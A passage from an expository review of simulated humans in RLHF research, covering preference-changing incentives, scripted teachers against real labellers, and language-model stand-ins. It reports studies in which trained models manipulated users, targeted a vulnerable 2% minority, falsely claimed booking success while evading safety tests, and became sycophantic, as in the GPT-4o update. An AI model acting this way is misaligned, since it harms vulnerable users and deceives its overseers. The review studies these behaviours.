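Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can change once and never change back. If the AI can satisfy the changed person even slightly more per step, on average, than it could ever satisfy the original, changing the person becomes the best plan over a long enough period.

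Letting the original Bob decide fails in the case of Derek, whom the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants to be a poet whether or not it makes him happy, and he will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that serves his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, which his later self would rate at −10 points a step. And if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, serving them means keeping him one. All eight objectives that the paper compares have drawbacks.

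| Whose preferences the AI serves | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| The person's at the start | Prevents changes of mind, and makes Derek a poet |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out helping people to better values, and still makes Derek a poet |
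| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Favours quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Those of one chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Those of every version the person could become, all of whom must prefer the AI's behaviour to inaction | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

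No better formula can fix this from the numbers alone, because the same numbers can also describe a case where influence is welcome. If Bob were instead a tired woman whose AI personal trainer nudged her until she was energetic and glad of the nudges, changing her in this way would seem like good service.

This removes the single true reward that experimenters usually use to score the learner in a toy environment. They can still report a score for each version of the person, as in Bob's table, and show where the versions disagree. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every version's preferences and how its actions change them, so their examples show what an AI would have a reason to do, but not how easily people change.

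### Two per cent of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would find such incentives by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst.

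| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about an error in the booking tool | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

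The model learned all this within a few rounds, even though much of it contradicted its safety training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, did the same.

These users all rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. So the researchers made only some of the therapy users easy to manipulate. Each conversation began with a description of the user, which implied that manipulable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. When just 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not reveal that the manipulable users were gullible.

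The remedies mostly failed. Adding standard safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to discourage users from travelling, which was harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the trained model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

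Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) could not distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original. Such tests measure average behaviour, and this model behaved well on average.

No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting, where harmful choices reliably prove enjoyable, is unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That is a reasonable defence of the 2% experiment, but it doesn't establish how large the minority is or how clearly its members could be identified from real conversations.

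Each conversation in the therapy experiment lasted one turn, so the chatbot had no chance to change its simulated users before they rated it. A fixed rule that rewarded the chatbot for encouraging some users and being honest with others would have taught it the same targeting. The experiment does need users who differ, and a chatbot that can see signs of the difference. A toy environment that pools everyone's ratings and hides who gave them could not produce this targeting.

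### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

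This matches the direction of Williams and colleagues' results but is not a controlled test of them, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. A controlled test would require training two otherwise identical models, one with real users' ratings and one without.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before release, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' response. If people's approval is misleading as a training signal, it will also be misleading as a test of the trained model.

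In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people later regret. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that it could make other problems worse, because a longer period gives an AI more time to benefit from changing someone, and the person it has changed may still be satisfied in the long term.

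*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) provides more recent evidence from real users, describing how developers repeatedly improved chatbots already in public use. The developers trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs up, but found these predictions too easy to exploit as a direct training target. Users often left clarifying questions unrated and gave the thumbs up to the final answer instead, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. They also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor scored flattery highly. The developers now use the predictions only to help rank candidate answers.

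These biases come partly from when people rate, and most simulated humans lack this source of bias because they rate whatever the experimenter asks them to. A simulated user could easily be given a fixed rule that skips questions and usually rates the last message. Neither company's account shows a model singling out vulnerable users, so that part of Williams and colleagues' findings still has evidence only from simulation.

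### Freezing the human

An experimenter can apply the leave-one-out test here by freezing the human's reactions. If Bob's preferences are frozen, he scores every conspiracy theory at −100 and the AI never shows him one, so the conversion depends entirely on his ability to change. Similarly, in the advice setting, the model gained by steering users because the harmful choice improved their later ratings. If the choice had not affected those ratings, the model would not have gained.

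A frozen Minecraft builder would be a recording of someone who built alone. It would never remove the assistant's misplaced blocks, so the assistant could not learn from corrections. The therapy users, by contrast, are effectively frozen already, and a user who enjoys agreement is enough to produce the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o.

A simulated human who reacts to the AI can be simple. Bob is only a two-state rule, and the cook in Fisac and colleagues' model is a Boltzmann chooser with the robot's belief as an extra input. Finding out how quickly real people change, and in what direction, is much harder. Ratings that each person gives only once cannot show this, so estimating how far an AI would shift people's preferences requires data from the same people over time.

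## Have results from scripted teachers held up with real people?

Testing whether scripted teachers mislead researchers requires training the same method twice, once on a scripted teacher's answers and once on people's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled RLHF up to deep neural networks, did this. Researchers still usually test with scripted teachers, though. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier benchmarks for comparisons all relied on them, and *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as common practice.

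### How much is a human answer worth?

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and showed them pairs of clips one to two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer. The scripted teacher, like B-Pref's Oracle, always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, the researchers compared robots trained on 700 human answers with robots trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted ones, and scored them all by the true reward.

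Depending on the task, agents needed between one and two times as many human answers as scripted ones to learn equally well. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot learning to walk, which learned more from people than from the scripted teacher. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers often did about as well as 3,300 scripted ones.

These ratios are rough because each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results are averages of three or five runs. Time was short, so one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the robot tasks.

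Random mistakes alone could explain a shortfall of this size. By the earlier formula for bits per comparison, an answer that is right 89% of the time carries half as much information as one that is always right, and one that is right 92% of the time carries 60% as much. A scripted teacher with an error rate of about 10% might therefore have predicted most of the robot and Atari results. Christiano and colleagues suggest two further causes. Contractors may have judged by different standards, and because they worked at uneven rates, their answers may have been concentrated at particular stages of training.

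The researchers also adapted the robot tasks to suit human judges. The original rewards penalised large motor forces, which people can't see in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. If they had kept it, the scripted teacher's judgements would have used information the contractors didn't have, and the gap would probably have been wider. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks where people can see only part of what matters.

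### Failures that people did not repeat

A method's failure with a simulated human transfers only if real people share the flaw that caused it. Even a scripted teacher that never errs has a flaw that real people don't share, because its behaviour depends only on the hand-written reward.

In the Atari racing game Enduro, the player has to pass other cars. Early in training, an agent drives almost at random and rarely passes any, so the scripted teacher had little to reward and the agent learned slowly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score.

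The contractors helped Ant in a similar way. Their instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than people's judgments. Random error probably doesn't explain the human advantage, since B-Pref's randomly erring teachers mostly trained worse robots than its perfect teacher did. However, the human advantage on Ant rests on a single run.

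Yuan and colleagues found more cases with a much larger group of labellers. They paid about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips, after showing them five examples with an expert's analysis. They discarded labels from workers who disagreed too often with expert answers. In a test on one driving task, the examples and filtering together raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The agents were trained by offline reinforcement learning, which means they learned from recordings of earlier behaviour instead of acting for themselves.

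With 2,000 comparisons per game, the crowd's labels led to a higher average score than the scripted ones on each of five Atari games. In three of the games, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. In Breakout, the average score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted labels. An experimenter who had tried only the scripted teacher might have wrongly concluded that comparisons cannot teach Breakout.

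The same study trained simulated cars in three traffic situations. Cars trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 70% for the hand-written reward. Most of the gain over scripted labels came from left turns, where success rose from 52% to 70%. Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-trained cars as more cautious and more inclined to follow the rules, although the hand-written reward already combined eight factors.

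Success with a scripted teacher did not guarantee success with people either. In the Atari game Qbert, Christiano and colleagues' agent eventually did almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when it learned from scripted answers, but it never got past the first level when it learned from the contractors. The researchers suspect this is because very short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

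Yuan and colleagues got the opposite result in Qbert, with an average score of 11,302 from crowd labels and 8,171 from scripted ones. People can evidently judge Qbert well enough under some conditions. But this agent learned from recordings, so it may not have had to discover how to finish the first level. The two studies also don't isolate the effect of clip length.

### When one moment outweighs the rest

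The standard reward model makes two assumptions about how people judge a clip. The value of each moment depends only on what is happening at that moment, and people add up the moments with equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop both. In their model, a person chooses between clips by the Boltzmann formula, but the score of each clip is a weighted sum:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

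The reward r for each moment can depend on everything that has happened in the clip so far. The weight w can depend on the whole clip, and the weights add up to one. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns r and w from the comparisons.

Suppose one clip shows a robot taking four good steps worth 1 point each and then falling, which is worth −3. In a second clip, it stands still for five steps and earns nothing. Someone who gives the fall and each good step an equal weight of 0.2 scores the first clip at 0.2 and picks it 55% of the time. Someone who gives the fall a weight of 0.6 and each good step 0.1 scores it at −1.4 and picks it only 20% of the time. A standard model could match this one answer by exaggerating the penalty for falling, but it could not match all the answers of someone whose attention shifts from clip to clip.

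Kim and colleagues compared their model with the standard one and with a model that remembers earlier moments but still weights them equally. The tasks were guiding the Ant robot through mazes, making one- and two-legged robots move forward, and lifting or moving objects with a robot arm. The researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset themselves, and a scripted teacher provided labels for comparison. The table gives averages over four datasets per group and eight runs per dataset. The arm scores are success rates, and on the other tasks a score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour.

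| Task and labels | Standard model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Mazes, human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion, scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Locomotion, human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm, scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm, human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

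The three models rank in the same order with scripted and human labels in the mazes and on the robot arm. In locomotion, the top two swap places because of a single dataset, recordings of a one-legged hopper that mix expert and mediocre behaviour. On this dataset, the model with memory scored 86 to the Preference Transformer's 39 with scripted labels, but 39 to its 69 with human labels. Without this dataset, the Preference Transformer leads in locomotion with both kinds of label. The hopper's scores varied widely between runs, and the human result comes from one set of 100 labels, so another 100 might well produce a different order.

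The gaps between models changed much more than the models' ranking. In locomotion, the Preference Transformer beat the standard model by half a point with scripted labels and by 21 points with human labels. A researcher with only a scripted teacher would have had no reason to use the new model for these robots.

Better modelling of people cannot fully explain the Preference Transformer's success, because in the mazes it beat the standard model by 24 points even when the labels came from a scripted teacher that weighs every moment equally. Kim and colleagues think that using the history of a clip gives the robot a reward that is easier to learn from. The advantage grew when human labels replaced scripted ones, by about 5 points in the mazes, 21 in locomotion and 2 on the robot arm, and this increase is the part that plausibly comes from modelling people.

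The researchers also compared their own labels with the scripted teacher's and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher preferred an Ant robot that was nearer the goal but lying on its back, while the human labeller preferred the one still on its feet. Careless mistakes are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the labellers knew the tasks well and had helped design the study.

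Some of the disagreement was deliberate, though. The labelling instructions were to mark down a robot that was falling, flipped over or walking abnormally, even if it had travelled further, so anyone following them would disagree with a teacher that only adds up reward. The locomotion rewards still included a penalty for effort, which is hard to judge from a video and may explain part of the drop when human labels replaced scripted ones.

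Offline tests can also make transfer look better than it is. Zhou and Biyik (2026) explain in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that an algorithm trained on recordings of experts will mostly copy the experts, regardless of the reward. Something similar may have happened on one of Kim and colleagues' walking datasets, half of which was expert behaviour. All three reward models scored between 108 and 111 on it, whether the labels came from the scripted teacher or from people. A match like this is no evidence that the scripted teacher resembled the human one.

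### Rankings with crowd workers

Yuan and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with their crowd workers. They tested a plain reward model and a transformer based on Kim and colleagues' design, each with three standard offline learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) on three groups of tasks. The transformer outperformed the plain model in four of the nine combinations of algorithm and task group with scripted labels, and in eight with crowd labels.

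With scripted labels, the two models scored about the same on average over all nine contests, at 45.8 for the transformer and 46.1 for the plain model. With crowd labels, the transformer rose to 47.8 and the plain model fell to 42.6. The difference is in the same direction as in Kim and colleagues' study, which used different labellers. But about three-quarters of the plain model's fall came from one contest, locomotion with TD3BC, and each result averages only three runs.

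The ranking of the learning algorithms was much more stable. Across both reward models and both kinds of label, IQL averaged 60 to 62, CQL 41 to 49 and TD3BC 26 to 35. Labels from a scripted teacher were enough to show that IQL was the best of the three by a wide margin, but not to choose between two reward models whose scores with those labels were within a point of each other.

Christiano and colleagues compared several versions of their method using only scripted labels, so some important rankings remain untested with real people. For example, asking questions throughout training worked better than asking them all at the start. With early questions only, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. People's answers would probably also need to keep up with the agent's changing behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show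 this.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Zhou and Biyik give the clearest example of a ranking that disappeared. They study active learning, in which the learner picks the comparisons it expects to be most informative. They developed a method that tracks the uncertainty in a neural reward model with little computation, and tested it alongside four alternatives on 12 robot and maze tasks. Each learner started with eight labelled pairs and then asked 60 questions. The scripted teacher followed the Boltzmann formula and got roughly 5 to 15% of its answers wrong. The score was how much probability the learner gave to the correct answers on new pairs.

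With this teacher, three of the five methods did significantly better when they chose their questions than when they asked at random. Zhou and Biyik's own method predicted at least as well as the others, although choosing questions gave it only a small and statistically uncertain advantage (p = 0.077). The researchers then repeated the test with Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels. None of the five methods predicted the crowd's answers well, and none did better by choosing its questions. They report this result only as an average over the 12 tasks, so choosing questions may still have helped on some of them.

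Their explanation is that the crowd contained people with different preferences. Their method keeps one best guess about the reward, with bell-shaped uncertainty around it, so it cannot represent two groups who want different things. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Yuan and colleagues' filter had removed labels from workers who often disagreed with experts, which should also have removed some of the differences in preference.

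A simpler possibility is that the crowd's answers were noisier. Assuming that mistakes are equally likely on every pair, even a learner that has found the true reward can achieve an average log-probability of at most about −0.20 if 95% of answers agree with that reward, and about −0.50 if only 80% do. Noisier answers also make every question less informative, so choosing questions well helps less. Simulated humans could separate the two explanations, with one simulation using a single teacher who makes more mistakes and another using several accurate teachers with different rewards. Whichever removed the benefit of choosing questions would be the more likely explanation.

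When Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the rewards these methods had learned from scripted labels, all the methods produced agents of similar quality, even though some had predicted the answers clearly better than others. A comparison that stops at the reward model may therefore fail to transfer to robots' behaviour, even without a switch from scripted teachers to real people.

### What the scripted teachers lacked

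Random error plausibly explains the cases where people's answers were somewhat less useful than scripted ones. It does not explain why people did better in Enduro, Breakout and left turns, or why careful labellers who knew the task disagreed so often with the scripted teacher.

Several of these cases suggest that people judge a clip partly by how well the AI would do after it ends, as Dandekar and colleagues propose. A car closing in on another is about to pass it, and an Ant robot on its back will not reach the goal however near it is. A scripted teacher that only adds up the reward within the clip cannot take this into account.

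Kim and colleagues' results also support including a second feature, people's tendency to let a few moments dominate their judgment. When human labels replaced scripted ones, the model that had memory but weighted all moments equally lost about 15 points in both the mazes and locomotion. The Preference Transformer, which can weight moments unequally, lost less than one point in the mazes and gained almost four in locomotion. The two models also use different types of neural network, which may explain some of the difference. B-Pref's Myopic teacher lacks this feature because it always favours the end of a clip, whatever happens there.

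These experiments could not have shown whether some of the other features in earlier sections matter. The researchers told people what the goal was and scored the result with a hand-written reward, so the experiments did not test whether a learner can discover what people themselves want. In the offline studies, people labelled recordings before the agent existed, so they could not react to it.

The two suspected features would take little work to test. An experimenter could add a rule that the scripted teacher always prefers a robot on its feet to a fallen one, then relabel Kim and colleagues' locomotion clips and retrain all three reward models. If the standard model's score dropped from about 80 to near the 62 it reached with human labels, while the Preference Transformer's held steady, the rule would probably have captured much of what the scripted teacher was missing. If nothing changed,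 the experimenter could next make the teacher weight some moments more than others.

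## Can a language model stand in for the human?

Experimenters can add missing features to a scripted teacher one at a time, but only if someone has noticed them. A language model playing a judge or a customer might reproduce human habits that no experimenter thought to list, because it has learned from enormous amounts of human writing. However, the experimenter loses some control. An experimenter can remove the bias of B-Pref's Myopic teacher by changing one number, but can't look up which biases a prompted model has. The model's answers also come with no known true reward to score a learner against.

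### Thirteen annotators with added noise

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, made an early case for replacing human annotators with language models. They prompted commercial models to compare pairs of answers to everyday instructions, such as a request for help with handwriting. A single prompt to GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowd worker did. But GPT-4 answered far more consistently than people do, so they built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different models, prompt formats and examples. For training, they also flipped a quarter of the pool's answers at random. A thousand comparisons cost $6 with the simulated annotators and $300 with crowd workers.

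The researchers then used the same methods to train one set of models on simulated comparisons and another on crowd workers' comparisons. Simulated annotators judged the first set and crowd workers judged the second, comparing each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

Across all the systems in the study, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. This overstates how well the simulation works, because it includes ready-made models such as GPT-4, which learned from neither set of comparisons and differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Without them, the correlation is 0.94 across six models. Two of those learned only from example answers, so the other four are the real test of transfer. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the win rate of the model it started from.

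| Method | Simulated annotators | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning on a learned reward) | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 (keeping the answer with the highest learned reward) | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration (training on answers picked that way) | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME (training on the winner of each comparison) | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, though this would happen by chance one time in 24. The sizes match well for PPO and less well for the others, and sampling error could account for much of the difference. Two more methods did badly in simulation, so the researchers never tested them with human judges and would not have noticed if either had been wrongly rejected.

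Dubois and colleagues also tried removing the variation by using a single GPT-4 prompt. With crowd workers' comparisons, and with the noisy pool, optimising the learned reward harder raised win rates up to a point and then lowered them. Gao and colleagues had measured the same over-optimisation with a gold reward model. With the single prompt, win rates did not decline. An experimenter who used only that prompt would have optimised for much too long and ranked best-of-1024 well above PPO, although people preferred PPO. Yet the single prompt agreed with people's verdicts more often than the noisy pool did, so a high agreement rate does not guarantee that a method will behave with simulated feedback as it does with feedback from people.

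The decline seems to have been absent mostly because the labels lacked noise. Random flips alone appeared to bring it back, though it was strongest when the researchers also used all 13 annotators. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the decline also appeared with Gao and colleagues' gold model, whose labels were always consistent. Perhaps consistent labels only delay the decline beyond the range that Dubois and colleagues tested.

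### Useful labels and faithful labels

Adding noise made the simulation more faithful but made its labels less useful for training. When people judged the results, PPO trained on the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% won by the model it started from. PPO trained on the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and PPO trained on human comparisons won 55%. The single prompt is therefore the better choice for training a chatbot, but the noisy pool is better for predicting how a method will behave with people. Evidence that synthetic labels train good models doesn't show that they can predict this behaviour.

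In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) addressed the developer's question by comparing human and synthetic data at equal budgets. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one a cent or two, so $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or between 50,000 and 100,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as every human dataset.

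With a budget of $13,000, the best human dataset overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but human data did not catch up on summarisation. Splitting the budget between human and synthetic data generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better source. Human data also varied a lot in quality. One dataset, with preferences inferred from Reddit scores, made all three models worse than before training.

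Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data contained generated conversations and answers as well as labels, so their models were partly copying an existing assistant. A language model also judged the results. Its judgements matched those of two human raters about as often as the raters' judgements matched each other, but both raters were members of the research team and they checked only 50 comparisons per task. If the labelling model and the judging model share biases that people don't have, synthetic data will look better than it is.

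Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, measured how well a reward model predicts people's own choices, which is closer to faithfulness. They took 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs. It picked the same answer as the user 68% of the time. A reward model trained on 45,000 of the users' labels predicted people's choices on specialised prompts better than one trained on 110,000 of Gemini's. Adding Gemini's labels to the users' labels did not help.

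The synthetic labels helped only when the researchers gave each training example its own weight and tuned the weights to improve predictions of 3,000 selected human comparisons. The weighted mixture then did better than human labels alone, but human judgments still determined how much each synthetic label counted.

These results are compatible with those of Banerjee and colleagues, because synthetic labels can predict people's choices less well and still be better value for money. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, 45,000 human labels would cost $58,500, and 110,000 synthetic ones would cost between about $1,100 and $2,100.

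An agreement rate of 68% does not show how well Gemini models people. If it always picked the answer that most people prefer, and individual users sided with the majority 68% of the time, it would predict majority opinion perfectly and still agree with users only 68% of the time. But in the rug world, a stand-in that always got the rug backwards and everything else right would also score 68% if the rug decided 32% of comparisons. A learner trained on its answers would infer that people enjoy stepping on rugs. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at which questions the stand-in and users disagree on.

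### Customers who are too easy to serve

A stand-in that holds a conversation has more chances to go wrong than one that compares two answers, because it also decides what to reveal and how to react to mistakes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people do so in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and compared them with 31 simulators that dealt with the same agent. The table gives the share of customers' messages that showed each behaviour.

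| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Politeness | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might start by saying only that they need help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, simulators were less likely than people to complain and more likely to suggest something else.

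Zhou and colleagues combined such measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, it compares the simulator's rate M with people's rate H:

match = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

By this formula, GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The index averages four groups of behaviour scores with two other scores. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and the other measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0 on the index, compared with 92.7 when groups of people are compared with each other.

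Easy customers make the agent look more capable. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It completed fewer with four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

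Simulated customers also gave more positive feedback than people did. GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's, overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the overall experience by 18%. It rated task success slightly lower than people did. Inflating every rating equally would do little harm, because a learner needs only the differences between ratings. But if a simulator rates nearly every conversation as very human-like, its ratings give a learner little signal for making the agent less robotic. The benchmark's automatic check was also a poor substitute for people's judgment, since people judged that the task had succeeded in 71% of the conversations it marked as failures.

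More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-5, and general capability went reliably with a higher index only within OpenAI's GPT series. When the researchers used their findings to write a more human persona for GPT-5-mini, some behaviours moved closer to people's, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This is a problem for the leave-one-out test, because an experimenter who adds one human trait by prompting may change several others too.

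A single index can also hide what matters for a particular claim. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for matching people's communication style. Yet across groups of equally difficult tasks, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its success rates with people by about 10 percentage points on average, while its success rates with different groups of people differed by about 8. GPT-4o may therefore be an adequate substitute for human customers when estimating how often this agent succeeds.

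The participants were role-playing with no money of their own at stake, so real customers might be even less like the simulators. Because all the human conversations also involved the same agent, the study cannot show whether simulators would rank several agents as people do.

### What simulators miss and what they invent

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 recorded chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. The people in them had their own reasons for using a chatbot and weren't role-playing. The researchers extracted each user's goal and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 types.

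The researchers compared how common each type was among real and simulated users, using the KL divergence in both directions. The divergence from real to simulated users is high when simulators rarely do something that people often do, and the reverse divergence is high when simulators often do something that people rarely do. For example, if half of real users are terse but only 5% of simulated ones are, the first divergence is 0.83 and the second is 0.49. The Jensen-Shannon divergence captures both failures by comparing each group with the average of the two. The table shows this measure, and lower is better.

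| Users compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed human behaviours and invented new ones to about the same degree (0.260 and 0.256). It did well at asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and correcting errors. It missed people's terse messages, businesslike exchanges and blunt commands, and it added enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells. Part of the gap may be due to the assistant, because the simulated users talked to a newer one than the real users had, and a better assistant may be thanked more. But Zhou and colleagues kept the agent the same and still found simulators too polite and too wordy.

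Combining simulators helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, they closed about 9% of Gemini's gap on coding and 2% on writing. The simulators have to differ in useful ways. Pairing Gemma-4-31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, gave a worse match on coding than Gemma alone (0.346 against 0.297, where lower is better).

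Many of the simulators were much more like each other than like people. In 30% of the pairwise comparisons, the divergence between two simulators was below 0.10, less than half the smallest gap between any simulator and real users. Showing that a method works with five simulators may therefore add little evidence to showing that it works with one.

Size did not reliably help here either, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched people better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Training a model to simulate users gave mixed results. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained this way, did about as well as the best general models on coding (0.247) but scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' customer-service index. Researchers therefore need to check a simulator against people in each new setting.

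### A weaker model as the supervisor

Language models can also stand in for people who know less than the AI they supervise. If an AI writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody will be able to judge reliably whether the code is safe. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a miniature version of this problem with a small language model as the supervisor and a large one as the AI. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and the large model trained on those labels. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

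share recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

If the three accuracies are 70%, 60% and 80%, the large model has recovered half the gap. It would recover none if it only matched its supervisor's accuracy.

On a set of standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much poorer on the task closest to value learning, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer.

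In toy-environment terms, the small model is the simulated human and the correct answers define the true reward. Its errors depend on the question, unlike those of B-Pref's Mistake teacher. But it was trained on the correct answers, so it represents someone who knows too little, not someone who wants something different.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their test may be too easy. First, a large model may never have learned how small models err, which makes it less likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people err, and could learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. Second, the large models' training data included human text that demonstrates human-level performance on such tasks. Knowledge that no person has would appear less directly in that text, and weak labels might be less able to bring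 it out. People's errors may also differ in kind from those of small models.

Wen and colleagues' experiment, published a year later, used real people as supervisors, so it bears on the worry about human errors. It produced models that were more convincing but no more correct, a far less hopeful result than Burns and colleagues'. The supervisors may not be the only reason for the contrast, since Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning while Burns and colleagues trained directly on labels. The experiment also does not remove the second difference, because people could answer all of its questions given enough time.

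### Which claims a stand-in can support

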